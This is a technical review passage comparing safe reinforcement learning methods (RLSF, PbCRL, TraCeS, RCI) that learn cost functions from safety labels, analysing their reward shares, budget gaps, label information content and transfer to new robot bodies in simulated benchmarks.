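These runs also let us split RLSF's lost reward on Push into two parts. With a budget of 35, RLSF's policy had a true cost of 20.05 and earned 1.07, which is 3.70 less than the baseline. With a budget of 20, the baseline had almost the same true cost, 19.82, and earned 1.81. About 2.96 of the 3.70 is therefore reward that the baseline also loses when its true cost is that low. The other 0.74 must come from something else, such as badly placed flags or poor training. RLSF earned 59% of the baseline's reward at nearly equal true cost, compared with 22% when both had a budget of 35.

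Li and colleagues instead argue from the same runs that a uniform budget makes the hard tasks uninformative, since every method's reward on Push and Button falls close to zero. That is a fair reason to set budgets by task, but it also means that a reward share applies only to the budget used to measure it. PbCRL's share was 67% on Push and 97% on Button with the original budgets, but 98% on Push and 68% on Button with a budget of 20.

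### Unused budget without lost reward

Low and colleagues used a budget of 25 on all their tasks. The cells again give the reward share and the unused budget, and the second column gives the baseline's unused budget.

| Task | Baseline's unused budget | RLSF | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle, level 1 | 14% | 90%, 94% | 93%, 35% |
| Point Circle, level 2 | −16% | 96%, 90% | 99%, 21% |
| Car Circle, level 1 | 6% | 78%, −35% | 95%, 55% |
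| Car Circle, level 2 | −13% | 85%, 19% | 94%, 52% |
| Ant | 42% | 67%, 77% | 87%, 22% |
| HalfCheetah | 92% | 82%, 98% | 79%, 10% |
| Hopper | −16% | 151%, 18% | 154%, 32% |
| Walker2d | 59% | 104%, 99% | 82%, 4% |
| AntRun | −2% | – | 86%, 14% |
| BallRun | 29% | – | 79%, 1% |
| CarRun | 12% | – | 98%, 7% |
| DroneRun | −33% | – | 96%, 46% |

On Walker2d, RLSF's policies had a mean cost of 0.3 and earned slightly more reward than the baseline. On Ant, they left less of the budget unused, with a mean cost of 5.8, but earned only two-thirds of the baseline's reward.

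This can happen with a speed limit. A robot that runs just below the limit for 1,000 steps has a cost of 0. If it ran 25 of those steps at full speed, which is twice the limit, it would travel 2.5% farther, so using the whole budget adds little reward for a robot that can hold its speed steady. Running at 60% of the limit also has a cost of 0 but loses a large part of the reward. The true cost records only whether the robot is above the limit, so it cannot distinguish a well-placed recovered limit from one that is much too low.

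Real robots speed up and slow down with every stride, so they need a lower average speed to stay under the limit nearly all the time. A larger budget lets them raise that average, which may be why the baseline's reward on HalfCheetah rose by 7% in the experiment with a uniform budget. A few extra fast steps could not produce a gain that large.

TraCeS had the opposite problem on HalfCheetah, a task of the same kind. Its mean cost was 22.4, ten times the baseline's, and it earned 21% less reward. On Walker2d, its reward share rose from 62% to 82% and then 87% as Low and colleagues increased the number of labelled trajectories from 1,000 to about 5,700 and then 10,000. The mean cost stayed between 20.7 and 24.1, so the unused budget barely reflects this improvement. RLSF received about 15,200 labelled trajectories on Walker2d, which may account for part of its lead.

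### What the baseline measures

If a policy trained on a recovered cost stays within the budget and has a reward share above 100%, the baseline must have earned less reward than the task allows within that budget.

On Hopper, TraCeS earned a reward of 1,611, compared with 1,046 for PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost and between 1,274 and 1,358 for the other four true-cost algorithms. The recovered cost may be easier to train on, but the TraCeS policy also receives the cost network's running summary of the episode, which the baseline does not, so the comparison does not test the recovered cost alone. PPO-Lagrangian's reward also varies widely on this task, with a standard deviation of 345 across runs. The best run that Chirra and colleagues report earned 1,705, with 0.19% of steps over the speed limit. If the two versions of Hopper match, TraCeS earned 94% of that run's reward, compared with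 154% of PPO-Lagrangian's.

Unsafe runs can also inflate a baseline's mean reward. On BallRun, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean reward of 580 with a standard deviation of 332, and a mean cost of 17.8 with a standard deviation of 28.9. Seven runs with a reward of about 460 and a cost near 8, plus one with a reward of about 1,400 and a cost near 90, would give almost exactly these figures. In that case, one policy that spent most of its 100-step episodes outside the boundaries raised the mean reward, although the mean cost still met the budget. TraCeS earned 457, which is 79% of the reported mean but 99% of what the seven safe runs would have averaged. Averaging the reward only over runs that meet the budget would remove this distortion.

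The choice of algorithm matters as much. On Point Push, Chirra and colleagues' best PPO-Lagrangian run earned 6.00, while the best run of SIM with the true cost earned 10.84 at nearly the same cost. RLSF's mean of 2.68 is 45% of the PPO-Lagrangian figure and 25% of the SIM figure. PPO-Lagrangian is the better reference for judging a recovered cost, since RLSF uses the same optimiser and only the cost differs. The highest safe reward from any algorithm better indicates how much reward can be earned safely on the task.

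By the first standard, Chirra and colleagues conclude that RLSF reaches roughly 80% of the best PPO-Lagrangian run on seven of their 11 tasks.

### How caution sustains itself

A false alarm in RLSF can last because the policy avoids the flagged states and so collects no new labels there. Suppose the walls on Circle are at 0.7, and early in training the robot visits the strip between 0.6 and 0.7 a hundred times, 60 of them in unsafe episodes. RLSF then flags the strip. Another 21 visits in safe episodes would bring the safe count to 61, against 60 unsafe, and remove the flag, but the policy doesn't make them because it has learned to stay out.

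Chirra and colleagues saw the effect when they shrank the buffer that stores past labels. When it held only 100,000 steps, or about two rounds of data collection, the policies became overly conservative. The researchers suggest that the network's estimates drift in both directions as old labels drop out. New labels would then correct the drift towards too little caution, but the drift towards too much caution would build up because the policy avoids the states where new labels could correct it.

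The explanation is plausible, but the experiment varied only the buffer size, so it cannot distinguish forgetting from avoidance. A researcher could keep the small buffer and add a few episodes per round in which the policy ignores the recovered cost. If the excess caution disappeared, avoidance would be the main cause. These episodes are harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would have to enter places that the recovered cost marks as dangerous.

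Avoiding wrongly flagged states cannot fully explain RLSF's poor result on Goal. At the end of training, Li and colleagues measured a recovered cost of 89.5 per episode and a true cost of 8.2, so the policy was still spending at least 81 steps of an average episode in states that RLSF had wrongly flagged. These visits may not correct the flags, because under RLSF's labelling rule one unsafe step adds another unsafe label to every safe state in the episode. The recovered cost was also still far above the budget of 20, so $\lambda$ would have kept rising.

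### Loosening the limit

If a recovered cost is too high, the simplest remedy is to raise the budget to match. Chirra and colleagues tried this on Car Circle, where RLSF earned 65% of the baseline's best reward. They added a fixed allowance $\Delta$ to the budget of zero, and larger allowances gave better performance.

The allowance weakens RLSF's safety guarantee. Let $b(\pi)$ be the amount by which the recovered cost overestimates the true cost of policy $\pi$. Training now keeps the recovered cost at or below $d+\Delta$, so the true cost satisfies

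$$J_c(\pi)\le d+\Delta-b(\pi).$$

The guarantee holds only if $\Delta\le b(\pi)$, but the overestimate $b(\pi)$ varies with the policy, and Chirra and colleagues note that nobody can work it out in advance. Suppose the recovered walls are at 0.6 and the true walls are at 0.7. A policy that spends ten steps per episode in the strip between them has a recovered cost of 10 and a true cost of 0. A policy that spends two steps in the strip and eight outside the true walls has the same recovered cost but a true cost of 8. An allowance of 10 permits both, and the second may well earn more reward because the circle extends beyond the walls.

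Part of the improvement may come from $\lambda$ being able to fall again, which any positive allowance permits and a budget of zero prevents, rather than from tolerating false alarms. Training PPO-Lagrangian on the true cost with the same allowances would show how much reward comes from this effect alone.

PPO-BT needs the opposite correction, because its recovered cost is too low. Li and colleagues trained it on Goal with stricter limits of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. Its true cost fell, but it gave up more reward for its safety than PbCRL did. They argue that moving the limit shifts every total by the same amount and leaves the distribution of costs just as distorted. They also say that a designer with only preference labels does not know the true budget, so has no number to adjust.

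PbCRL, however, has a similar setting, the width of its dead zone. Widening it from 0 to 2 lowered the true cost by 41% and the reward by 8% on Goal, and lowered them by 27% and 29% on Push. Li and colleagues chose a width of 1 because it gave the best balance of reward and cost and the closest match to the true cost distribution, but they needed the true cost to check either. The later stage of training adjusts the width using only labels. On Push, adding that stage lowered the cost from 37.5 to 34.9, just within the budget, and the reward from 3.77 to 3.20.

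When Low and colleagues lowered TraCeS's required share of acceptable episodes from 90% to 50%, all four test tasks went over budget, but the reward rose by only about 1% on Ant and AntRun and fell on Hopper and CarRun. A numerical setting made more difference on Ant, where lowering the floor on the logarithm of each step's factor from −7 to −10 raised the reward from 2,522 to 2,918 while the true cost stayed at 16.3.

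## Do accurate costs lead to good policies?

A recovered cost can be wrong at nearly every step and still define exactly the right training problem, and a cost that matches the true rule on every recorded step can train a less safe policy than one that doesn't. Both cases appear in the work of Gelo and colleagues, whose method, RCI, moves part of the cost of a violation to the steps before it.

### Moving cost between steps

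Their theorem rests on one condition. For every trajectory $\tau$, the redistributed costs $\tilde c_t$ must add up to the same total $C(\tau)$ as the original costs. The averages over any policy's trajectories are then equal too:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \tilde c_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[C(\tau)\big]\quad\text{for every policy }\pi .$$

The same policies are therefore within budget under either cost. The rewards haven't changed, so the best policy within budget is also the same. The Lagrangian objective has the same value under both costs for every policy and every $\lambda$.

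RCI preserves the best policy even when the network's predictions are inaccurate, because it adds any remaining error to the last step. Suppose the network predicts a total of 1 at every step of every episode. An episode that ends in a collision then gets a cost of 1 on its first step and 0 everywhere else, including the collision. A safe episode gets 1 on its first step and −1 on its last. The recovered cost misses every unsafe step, but the episode totals are still correct, at 1 and 0, so the best policy is the same.

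In the highway experiment, by contrast, RCI's cost was less accurate on the recorded steps than the Sparse baseline's, but its policies had fewer violations. This held even in the test that gave all methods the same budget and selection rule. Each recorded episode stops at its first unsafe step, so Sparse, which uses the stop label as its cost, agrees with the true rule on every recorded step, whereas RCI assigns cost to safe steps. According to the theorem, the two costs have the same best policy.

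Gelo and colleagues attribute the difference to the critic, the network that estimates how much cost will follow from each action. They mapped its predictions over the road. With the Sparse cost, the critic predicted almost no cost except at the final unsafe position, even for cars already dangerously close to other vehicles. With RCI, the predicted cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic. Because a critic predicts future cost, a good one should show that rise under either cost. The Sparse cost was therefore accurate but hard to learn from.

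### Discounting breaks the equality

The theorem requires undiscounted sums, but Gelo and colleagues define their constraint with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. A cost at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so moving it to another step changes the total. At $\gamma=0.99$, which Low and colleagues use for TraCeS, a cost of 1 counts as 0.37 at step 100 and 0.61 at step 50. Under a budget of 0.05, a policy could have a violation at step 100 in up to 13.7% of its episodes. If the recovered cost placed each of these violations at step 50, the limit would be 8.3%.

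RCI tends to move cost to earlier steps, so discounting makes its constraint stricter. Even in a safe episode, if the prediction rises by 0.25 at step 50 and falls by 0.25 at step 60, the undiscounted sum is 0 but the discounted sum is about 0.014. Some of RCI's safety advantage could therefore come from a stricter constraint instead of a better critic.

A researcher could restore the equality by shrinking each cost when moving it to an earlier step. A cost of 1 at step 100 would become 0.61 at step 50, which keeps the discounted total at 0.37. Comparing this version with the original would show how much of the advantage comes from discounting.

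### What the labels leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether data contain enough information for a purpose. They study rewards, but the test also works for costs. Let $f(c)$ be the labels that a cost $c$ produces, and let $g(c)$ be whatever the researcher wants to compute from the cost. The labels are sufficient if any two costs with the same labels also give the same result:

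$$f(c_1)=f(c_2)\;\Longrightarrow\; g(c_1)=g(c_2).$$

A per-state score sets $g(c)=c$, so it treats any difference between the recovered and true costs as an error. Training a policy doesn't require an exact match, because two different costs may permit the same policies.

The Cost-Threshold baseline has this kind of ambiguity because a constant added to both its total cost and its budget cancels out. On 500-step episodes, for example, the network could add 0.1 to every step's cost and 50 to the budget. Every step's cost would then be wrong, but the same policies would stay within budget if the total is a plain sum of step costs.

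Low and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity contributed to the baseline's erratic results. It could do so through discounting, since they write the baseline's constraint with discounted costs. At $\gamma=0.99$, adding 0.1 to the cost of each of 500 steps raises the discounted total by only 9.9, but the budget still rises by 50, so the limit becomes about 40 too loose. To score such a method fairly, a researcher should compare how far each episode's total is from its budget under the recovered and true costs.

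Results about rewards do not always carry over to costs, because a constraint compares a total with a fixed number. Potential shaping, a change to rewards that Skalse and colleagues build on, adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ at each step, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of an episode. Over a whole episode, these terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so the best policy for a reward stays the same. But if a cost is shaped this way with $\Phi(s_0)=3$, every total falls by 3, and a policy with a true cost of 27 passes a budget of 25 with a total of 24.

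Labels may also not be enough to decide which policies are safe. Suppose a robot's episode ends if it falls, nothing else has a cost, and the budget is 25. One cost function assigns a cost of 30 to a fall and another assigns 300. Both put every episode with a fall over budget, so they produce the same labels. A policy that falls in 10% of episodes has an average cost of 3 under the first function and 30 under the second, and collecting more labels can't settle which is right. Comparisons between episodes don't help either if the labeller always picks the one with the lower cost, because both functions rank the episodes in the same order. PbCRL therefore needs an assumption about how large the worst costs are.

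TraCeS avoids this problem by limiting the share of episodes that violate the constraint. That share depends only on the labels, so it is the same for any two costs that produce the same labels. This fits the paper's description of its per-step values as surrogates that do not identify the hidden cost. A poor per-state score is therefore weak evidence against TraCeS, because its network needs to predict the labels of the current policy's episodes correctly.

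Even there, better predictions can reduce the share of violations that TraCeS allows. Its cap on the average recovered cost is stricter than its target of 90% acceptable episodes, and becomes more so as the network grows more certain. If the network gives each violating episode a 0.2 probability of being acceptable, the cap allows 6.5% of episodes to violate. If each violating episode instead has a recovered cost of 7, the most that a single step can have, the cap allows only 1.5%.

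Low and colleagues prove a bound on the approximation that causes this. If $\hat p$ is the predicted probability that an episode is acceptable and $\epsilon$ is its smallest possible value, then

$$\log\mathbb{E}[\hat p]-\mathbb{E}[\log\hat p]\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

They expect the gap to shrink during training as the variance falls. But for a policy with exactly 10% violations, near-perfect predictions would have a variance of about 0.09, so the variance doesn't have to approach zero. The bound, which the paper describes as worst-case, also permits an enormous gap in long episodes, because $\epsilon$ can be as small as $e^{-3500}$ over 500 steps.

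### States from which failure is unavoidable

A different ambiguity arises when a robot has not yet violated a constraint but can no longer avoid doing so. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) study methods that infer constraints from safe demonstrations. They distinguish the failure set, such as the positions where a car is touching a tree, from the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which failure is unavoidable. A car moving too fast to avoid a nearby tree is in the tube before it hits anything. The tube includes the failure set, and its size depends on how well the car can brake and steer.

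An expert who never hits a tree also never enters the tube, since entering it would lead to a collision, and avoiding the tube means avoiding the trees inside it. The two constraints therefore have the same best policies, and we can't tell from safe demonstrations which one the expert followed. Qadri and colleagues prove that an idealised learner recovers the tube, provided the expert sometimes visits every state outside it.

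They tested this with a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle, using demonstrations from about 200 pairs of start and goal positions. The learned region looked similar to the tube and was larger for a car with weaker controls. But according to its caption, their chart of accuracy, precision and recall compares the learned region with the failure set. To show that the tube is the better match, they would need to score the learned region against both sets.

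Unsafe labels can have the same effect, although the proofs do not cover them. Suppose the walls on Circle are at $x=\pm0.7$, and a robot at $x=0.68$ is moving outward too fast to stop. Its state is safe under the benchmark's rule, but every episode that contains this state becomes unsafe, so RLSF with whole-episode labels gives the state a cost of 1. In RCI, a perfect predictor would reach 1 as soon as a violation became certain, which would leave no cost for the crossing itself. If the data came from a reckless policy, the predictor could reach 1 well before the point where a careful policy could no longer stop the robot.

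These costs count as false alarms when a researcher scores them against the true rule. With a budget of zero, they don't reduce the reward a policy can earn, because a policy that never crosses the walls never enters a state where the robot can't stop in time. With a positive budget they do matter, because they count toward the budget. If a robot spends three steps unable to stop and then ten steps outside the walls, its recovered cost could be 13 instead of 10.

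Researchers should therefore count false alarms inside the tube separately from those outside it. Computing the tube exactly is practical only for small problems; Qadri and colleagues used a grid of eight million points for a car with three state variables. On Circle, a researcher could restart the simulator from each wrongly flagged state and check whether a policy trained on the true cost can still avoid the walls.

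### Cost distributions and the final budget gap

Li and colleagues compared the quality of recovered costs with how closely the trained policies met their budgets. They measured quality by the 2-Wasserstein distance between the distributions of recovered and true episode totals. For two samples of $n$ episodes, this means sorting each set of totals, pairing them by rank and taking the root mean square difference:

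$$W_2=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat C_{(i)}-C_{(i)}\big)^2},$$

where $\hat C_{(i)}$ and $C_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest recovered and true totals. If three episodes have true totals of 0, 10 and 50 and recovered totals of 10, 20 and 30, the distance is 14.1.

The distance does not depend on which episode has which total. If the recovered totals of those three episodes were 50, 10 and 0, the distance would be 0, even though the safest episode would have the highest recovered cost. The distance also does not measure whether the cost falls on the right steps within an episode.

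The table gives results for three navigation tasks. Li and colleagues report only the size of the gap between final true cost and budget, so the signs here come from the final costs. Accuracy is the share of whole episodes that each method correctly classified as safe or unsafe.

| Task (budget) | Method | 2-Wasserstein distance | Final true cost relative to budget | Episode accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
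| Goal (20) | PbCRL | 16.8 | −1.5 | 87% |
| Goal (20) | PPO-BT | 42.7 | +6.9 | 85% |
| Goal (20) | RLSF | 68.1 | −11.8 | 83% |
| Push (35) | PbCRL | 20.3 | −0.1 | 86% |
| Push (35) | PPO-BT | 36.5 | +6.8 | 84% |
| Push (35) | RLSF | 82.4 | −14.9 | 80% |
| Button (40) | PbCRL | 44.3 | −2.5 | 80% |
| Button (40) | PPO-BT | 78.8 | +10.8 | 82% |
| Button (40) | RLSF | 165.5 | −35.7 | 73% |

Ignoring the signs, the correlation between distance and gap is 0.98, and it stays above 0.9 without the extreme result for RLSF on Button. But the nine points come from only three methods, which also differ in how they learn their costs.

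The study's dead-zone experiments are better evidence because they vary only one setting of PbCRL. On both Goal and Push, a smaller distance went with a final cost closer to the budget. On Goal, dead-zone widths of 0, 0.1, 1 and 2 gave distances of 38.9, 33.5, 16.8 and 29.1. The final costs were 8.1 and 7.5 over budget for the first two widths, and 1.5 and 3.5 under for the last two. On Push, the same widths gave distances of 36.1, 35.8, 20.3 and 23.6. The final costs were 7.5 and 5.3 over budget for the first two, and 0.1 and 4.1 under for the last two.

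Part of this relationship is arithmetic, however. The distance between two distributions is at least the difference between their averages. If a recovered cost is too low by an average of 7 per episode, and training brings the policy exactly to its recovered limit, the policy's true cost will exceed that limit by 7. The distance and the gap would therefore tend to rise together even if the shape of the distribution had no effect. Li and colleagues argue that the shape matters because true costs have a heavy tail. Reporting the difference in averages separately would show whether the rest of the distance helps predict the gap.

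The distance also doesn't show whether a policy will go over its budget or stay under it. PPO-BT on Button and RLSF on Push had similar distances of 78.8 and 82.4, but PPO-BT went over by 10.8 and RLSF stayed under by 14.9. When the gaps keep their signs, their correlation with distance becomes −0.78, so larger distances tended to go with safer policies. Small gaps are also hard to interpret, because PPO-Lagrangian missed the three budgets by 0.7, 1.2 and 1.8 even with the true cost. PbCRL's gap of 0.1 on Push therefore doesn't mean that its cost was better than the true one.

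Another problem is that the distance depends on the units of the recovered costs. PbCRL and PPO-BT both use a recovered limit of zero, so multiplying all their costs by a positive number doesn't change which policies are permitted, but it can change the distance a great deal. In the earlier example with a budget of 25, seven episodes cost 10 each and three cost 100 each, with recovered totals of −2 and 4 per episode, respectively. Adding 25 to align the limits gives totals of 23 and 29, and a distance of 40. Multiplying by 15 first gives −5 and 85, and a distance of 15.

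Li and colleagues normalised the costs of 5,000 sampled trajectories for a plot, but they don't explain how they put costs on one scale to calculate the distances. They can't have used unscaled totals from the final policies. On Push, PbCRL's final policy had an average recovered total of −0.7 and an average true total of 34.9, so the distance would be at least 35.6, but the reported distance is 20.3. For RLSF on Goal, the averages were 89.5 and 8.2, so the distance would be at least 81.3, but the reported distance is 68.1. The distances must come from different episodes, rescaled costs or both. Comparisons between methods with different cost units are uncertain until the conversion is known.

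### Accuracy on episodes and accuracy on steps

Episode accuracy separates the policies less clearly than the distance does. On Button, PPO-BT classified 82% of episodes correctly, but its policy exceeded the cost budget by 10.8. PbCRL classified 80% correctly, and its policy stayed 2.5 below the budget. The difference in accuracy is within the reported variation between runs, while the difference in the policies' costs is much larger.

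RLSF's accuracy on Goal was 83%, even though its recovered cost was about 11 times the true cost. Li and colleagues calculated this accuracy by combining the network's safety scores over an episode, whereas PPO-Lagrangian trains on the 0-or-1 costs that RLSF derives from those scores. The combined scores can classify most episodes correctly even when the 0-or-1 costs add up to far more than the true total.

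Episode accuracy is not a reliable measure of how well a method identifies unsafe steps. RLSF labels a group of steps unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, which is the standard rule in multiple-instance learning. Under this rule, a method's accuracy on episodes can differ greatly from its accuracy on individual steps.

Two models with the same accuracy on safe steps can have very different accuracy on safe episodes, depending on whether their mistakes are clustered. Suppose each model wrongly flags 0.1% of safe steps, and each episode lasts 500 steps. If the mistakes are independent, about 39% of safe episodes contain at least one flag. If they occur in runs of 50 steps, only about 1% do.

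A model can also have high episode accuracy but poor step accuracy. In an episode with 40 unsafe steps, flagging one of them classifies the episode correctly, so a model with perfect episode accuracy could find only 2.5% of the unsafe steps. The two measures must agree when each group contains one step, as in RLSF's tests on Goal. For longer episodes, the relationship depends on which states occur together. Li and colleagues had the true cost of every step, so they could have tested this relationship directly by reporting both accuracies for their nine results.

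### Training a new robot on a frozen cost

Most of these tests evaluate a policy that was trained together with its cost function. In RLSF, new labels correct the cost function whenever the policy commits a violation that the function missed, so the final policy's safety depends on all of those corrections, not only on the final cost function.

Freezing the cost and training a new agent from scratch is a stricter test. The new agent starts by acting randomly and passes through states that the original policy may have stopped visiting. If it finds a violation that increases its reward and that the cost doesn't flag, no new label will correct the cost.

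Chirra and colleagues tested this by freezing the Point robot's cost and training Doggo on it. Doggo was about as safe as with the true cost, but its reward was 2.00 instead of 2.69 on Circle (74% as much) and 1.20 instead of 1.45 on Goal (83% as much). With three runs each, these differences are about 1.9 and 0.9 standard errors, if the reported ranges are standard errors. Only Circle tests blame assignment, because the Goal labels covered single states.

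A new body makes the test harder because it changes which states the agent can reach and what happens after each action. Skalse and colleagues note that changing a reward on transitions that are impossible in the original environment does not affect the expected reward there. By the same reasoning, labels from the Point robot give no direct information about the cost of movements that only Doggo can make.

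Theoretical work on learning rewards from demonstrations reaches similar conclusions. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that a recovered reward may not generalise to new dynamics or new safety constraints. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), exact transfer to a broad range of dynamics requires learning the reward up to a constant. The paper also gives an example in which a reward learned from nearly optimal experts performs very poorly once the dynamics change.

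Whether a constraint transfers well depends on which robot it comes from and which robot uses it. Qadri and colleagues show that a constraint from a clumsy robot can be too strict for an agile one, which could escape from states where the clumsy robot was certain to fail. A constraint from a fully agile robot transfers well to a clumsier one. They also expect a less agile robot to be too cautious when trained with a moderately agile robot's constraint, but this seems wrong if the less agile robot's controls are a subset of the other's. The less agile robot is then certain to fail from any state where the other is, so it loses nothing by avoiding those states.

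Chirra and colleagues partly avoided the problem by leaving the robot's speed and acceleration out of the cost network's inputs. Without these inputs, the cost cannot directly represent that the robot is moving too fast to stop, and has to depend mainly on where the robot is. Qadri and colleagues similarly suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the robot's dynamics.

However, Doggo's low reward weakens the test. With the true cost, the best Point runs earned 45.26 on Circle and 26.16 on Goal, compared with Doggo's averages of 2.69 and 1.45. A robot that has barely learned its task can do little to exploit errors in the cost. The experiment also has no Doggo trained without a cost, so it is unclear how many violations the transferred cost prevented. Training a second Point robot on the frozen cost would help, because any new failures could not come from a change of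 body.

*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared several recovered costs by transferring them to new agents. It recovered the costs from demonstrations by a simulated ant, then used them to train a point robot and an ant with two disabled legs. For both new agents, the paper's own method did slightly better than one rival and much better than two others in both reward and violations.

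## How much of a score comes from easier labels?

When Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on Point Circle, their script gave each of about 890 episodes a single label. On Point Goal, it labelled all 1,000 steps in each of 7,892 episodes, about 7.9 million labels in total, so there was no need to infer which steps made an episode unsafe.

### How much information an episode's labels carry

Counting labels exaggerates some of these differences. Once a TraCeS checkpoint label changes, it cannot change back, so a full set of labels records only whether the verdict changed and, if so, in which interval. A 1,000-step episode with a label every 20 steps has 50 labels but only 51 possible label sequences. The 50 labels therefore carry at most $\log_2 51\approx 5.7$ bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

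| Labels on a 1,000-step episode | Where researchers used them | Labels | Possible outcomes | Most bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole episode | RLSF on speed-limited tasks; a TraCeS variant | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Checkpoint every 100 steps | A TraCeS variant | 10 | 11 | 3.5 |
| Checkpoint every 20 steps | TraCeS's main speed-limited results | 50 | 51 | 5.7 |
| One per step | RLSF on Goal and Push | 1,000 | $2^{1000}$ | 1,000 |

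The 25 labels in a 500-step Circle episode in TraCeS carry at most 4.7 bits in total. Step labels on Goal carry less than their limit of 1,000 bits in practice, because most steps are safe. If 3.5% of steps are unsafe, as for RLSF's final policy on Goal, the limit is about 219 bits. It is lower still when neighbouring steps tend to have the same label.

Checkpoints add no information about an episode that stays within budget, since a "not violated" verdict at the end implies the same verdict at every earlier checkpoint. They help only with episodes that go over budget, by narrowing down when that happened.

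### Segment length in RLSF

On Point Goal, where contacts with obstacles are brief, Chirra and colleagues also tried segments longer than one step. With these segments, the recovered cost overestimated the true cost by considerably more than on Point Circle, and performance dropped significantly.

The budget may be part of the reason. It is zero in all seven benchmark tasks with whole-episode labels and positive in all four with step labels. A good policy produces many safe episodes when the budget is zero, but a budget of 40 allows nearly every episode to contain an unsafe step and so be labeled unsafe. Suppose a Goal policy averages 35 unsafe steps per episode, in randomly timed contacts of ten steps each. Only about 3% of its episodes would contain no contact. With whole-episode labels, safe states would almost always be labeled unsafe, and RLSF would flag nearly every state.

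Segments of intermediate length might avoid this. For the same policy, only about 10% of 20-step segments would include part of a contact, and the labeller would give 50 verdicts per episode instead of 1,000. However, the recovered hazards would be too large. A safe step $m$ steps before the robot enters a hazard shares a $k$-step segment with the entry with probability $(k-m)/k$, which is more than half when $m<k/2$. If the robot always went on to enter the hazard, RLSF with 20-step segments would flag the last nine steps before entry. Visits in which the robot passes the hazard without touching it would add safe labels and reduce this margin.

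In driving, where early policies are unsafe almost everywhere, a researcher could start with step labels and lengthen the segments as the policy improves.

### Fewer checkpoints in TraCeS

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS with checkpoints every 20, 40 and 100 steps, using 1,000 labelled episodes per run. In a separate test, they labelled each episode only once, at its end, but used 5,000 episodes. Each cell gives the reward, then the mean true cost, with the cost's standard deviation across policies in brackets. The budget is 25.

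| Task | Every 20 steps | Every 40 steps | Every 100 steps | End only, 5,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,522; 16.3 (4.7) | 2,767; 14.3 (3.6) | 2,803; 14.0 (3.0) | 2,519; 16.6 (6.7) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,086; 21.3 (2.6) | 2,131; 28.3 (8.6) | 1,991; 22.6 (7.8) | 1,530; 50.8 (51.6) |
| Hopper | 1,426; 18.0 (4.7) | 1,505; 24.5 (13.3) | 1,502; 26.3 (20.2) | – |
| Walker2d | 1,657; 22.6 (8.1) | 1,398; 29.6 (12.5) | 1,380; 28.0 (10.5) | – |

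On Walker2d, moving from 20-step to 100-step intervals pushed the mean cost over budget and reduced the reward by 17%. But with eight runs per setting, the difference in cost is only about 1.2 standard errors. Ant's reward rose by 11% with a fifth of the labels, a difference of more than four standard errors. Low and colleagues suggest that good Walker2d policies operate close to the safety boundary, where small errors in blame matter, while Ant policies may have more room for error. This could explain why Ant did not get worse, but not why it improved.

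Cutting the labels from 50 to 10 per episode lowers the information limit only from 5.7 to 3.5 bits, so a modest effect on the averages is unsurprising. The effect on consistency was larger, with the standard deviation of the cost tripling on HalfCheetah and more than quadrupling on Hopper. Someone training a single policy would therefore face a greater risk of getting a bad one.

Each end-of-episode label carries at most one bit. On HalfCheetah, the mean cost was twice the budget, with a standard deviation of 51.6. Six policies with a cost of 22 and two with a cost of 137 would give almost the same figures, so most of the policies may have been safe. On AntRun, the mean cost was 26.6, slightly over budget. On CarRun, it was 6.2, but the reward was 10% lower than with 1,000 episodes and regular checkpoints.

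The end-only test changed both the kind of label and the number of episodes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing checkpoints. On Ant, 5,000 episodes with one label each gave about the same result as 1,000 episodes with 50 labels each, using a tenth as many labels in total. A run of 1,000 episodes labeled only at the end would show how much the extra episodes contributed.

### How many episodes, and which ones

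TraCeS reports its label counts in episodes. On the first level of Point Circle, it used 5,830 episodes with 25 labels each, or about 146,000 labels. In the same study, RLSF used 3,244 episodes with the same kind of labels, or about 81,000 labels. That is about 90 times as many as RLSF's designers used in their own test on Point Circle.

To compare the methods more evenly, Low and colleagues capped TraCeS below RLSF's number of episodes on three tasks.

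| Task | TraCeS episodes | TraCeS reward; cost | RLSF episodes | RLSF reward; cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle, level 1 | 3,000 | 40.6; 15.5 | 3,244 | 41.9; 1.6 |
| Point Circle, level 2 | 3,000 | 39.9; 22.2 | 3,422 | 39.9; 2.6 |
| Walker2d | 10,000 | 2,329; 20.7 | 15,227 | 2,798; 0.3 |

The TraCeS paper concludes that its method matched RLSF's reward with fewer labels. This fairly describes the Circle results, but on Walker2d TraCeS earned 17% less reward with a third fewer episodes. RLSF also had a much lower true cost on all three tasks. The test therefore gives little support to the claim that TraCeS uses labels more efficiently than RLSF.

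TraCeS compares more favourably with the Cost-Threshold baseline. With 1,000 labelled episodes each, TraCeS had a mean cost within budget on all 12 tasks, while Cost-Threshold did so on only two. TraCeS earned less than in its main results, by under 1% on CarRun and by 25% on Walker2d. However, the paper describes pretraining on an offline dataset for TraCeS and RLSF but not for Cost-Threshold. The 1,000 episodes are those used to retrain the network during policy learning, so they appear to exclude the offline dataset.

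Low and colleagues tested the value of pretraining by starting TraCeS with a random network on four tasks. The mean cost stayed within budget on all four, but the reward was lower than in the main results, by 8% on Ant, 18% on HalfCheetah, 15% on AntRun and 2% on CarRun. Pretraining seems to matter more for reward than for final safety, although the test did not include Hopper, where unsafe policies are a greater problem.

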